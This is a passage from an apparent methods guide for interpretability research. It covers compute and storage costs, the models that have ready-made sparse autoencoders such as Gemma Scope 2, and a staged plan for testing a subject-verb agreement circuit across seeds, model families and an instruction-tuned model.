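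Testing every pair of heads in all five Stanford copies would take less than nine minutes. Computing time is therefore rarely a good reason to study only one small model, and adding seeds mainly takes the researcher's time. In Pythia 6.9B, the researcher could first rank heads individually and then test only pairs among the top 50. Testing those 1,225 pairs takes about 11 minutes, but it could miss a backup head that ranks outside the top 50.

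Storage can also become a problem. Saving the residual stream after every layer for 10 million tokens, for example to train sparse autoencoders, takes about 184 gigabytes for GPT-2 small and 2.6 terabytes for Pythia 6.9B.

### Models with ready-made sparse autoencoders

Researchers can avoid much of this work by choosing a model that already has trained sparse autoencoders. As of 2025, *Model Selection Guide* lists the older sets in the table. The largest recent addition is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 family.

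| Model | Available tools |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Sparse autoencoders for most layers |
| Pythia 70M | Sparse autoencoders for all layers |
| GPT-2 medium, Pythia 160M, Llama 2 7B | Sparse autoencoders for some layers |
| Gemma 3 270M and 1B | Sparse autoencoders and transcoders for all layers, plus cross-layer transcoders |
| Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B | Sparse autoencoders and transcoders for all layers |

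*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes sparse autoencoders for three places in every layer, each with about 16,000 or 256,000 features. Four layers of each model also have versions with up to a million features. Every tool has a version for the base model and one for the instruction-tuned model. The second version started as a copy of the first, which makes it easier to compare features before and after instruction tuning. Some autoencoders were also trained with several random seeds, so researchers can check whether a feature depends on the autoencoder's random starting point.

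Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) lets anyone explore features of the 27B instruction-tuned Gemma model in a browser. Google DeepMind released these tools even though, according to its announcement, it had made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The suite makes it much easier to compare model sizes, but all five sizes belong to one family, so they are not independent samples. If researchers choose Gemma mainly because the tools exist, they will repeat the bias that made biologists favour convenient species.

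### A staged design for a small budget

A researcher with one graphics processor can study one model in depth first, then add more models only as long as the finding holds. For example, the study might be about how models make verbs agree with their subjects. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should predict " are" instead of " is".

1. **Find the mechanism in one small model.** The researcher writes 1,000 prompts in several variants, checks that GPT-2 small can do the task, and looks for the circuit using 700 of them. If the circuit fails on the other 300, the study stops there. If it works for only some variants, the researcher narrows the task to those before continuing.

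2. **Fix the prediction.** Before opening another model, the researcher writes down how to recognise the relevant heads by what they do. The prediction might be that ablating the five strongest will at least halve the logit difference between " are" and " is", that ablating five random heads from the same layers will lower it by less than a tenth, and that the loss on ordinary text will rise by less than 2%. If the researcher can't name a result that would count as failure, the finding is too vague to test in other models.

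3. **Test other seeds.** The researcher runs the test on the five Stanford copies with 200 prompts each. Ablating every head individually in all five takes about 15 seconds at the speed assumed above. If all five pass, the mechanism probably appears in at least 55% of training runs with that recipe. If three or fewer pass, the researcher stops and reports a finding about OpenAI's model, along with the number of copies that failed.

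4. **Test a second family.** The researcher chooses one model in advance, such as Pythia 410M, and confirms that it can do the task. If it can't, the test says nothing about the mechanism, and the researcher may replace it with another model chosen on task performance alone. If it can do the task but fails the prediction, the study stops and the claim covers only GPT-2 small's design. Trying more families until one passes would hide the failure.

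5. **Test one larger instruction-tuned model.** Gemma 3 4B is a reasonable choice because its weights take up about 8 gigabytes and Gemma Scope 2 covers both of its versions. The researcher gives it the same sentences to complete and applies the same test. If the prediction fails, one further test on the base version can show whether the mechanism was there before instruction tuning. The study ends after that, whatever the result, and the report lists every model tested.
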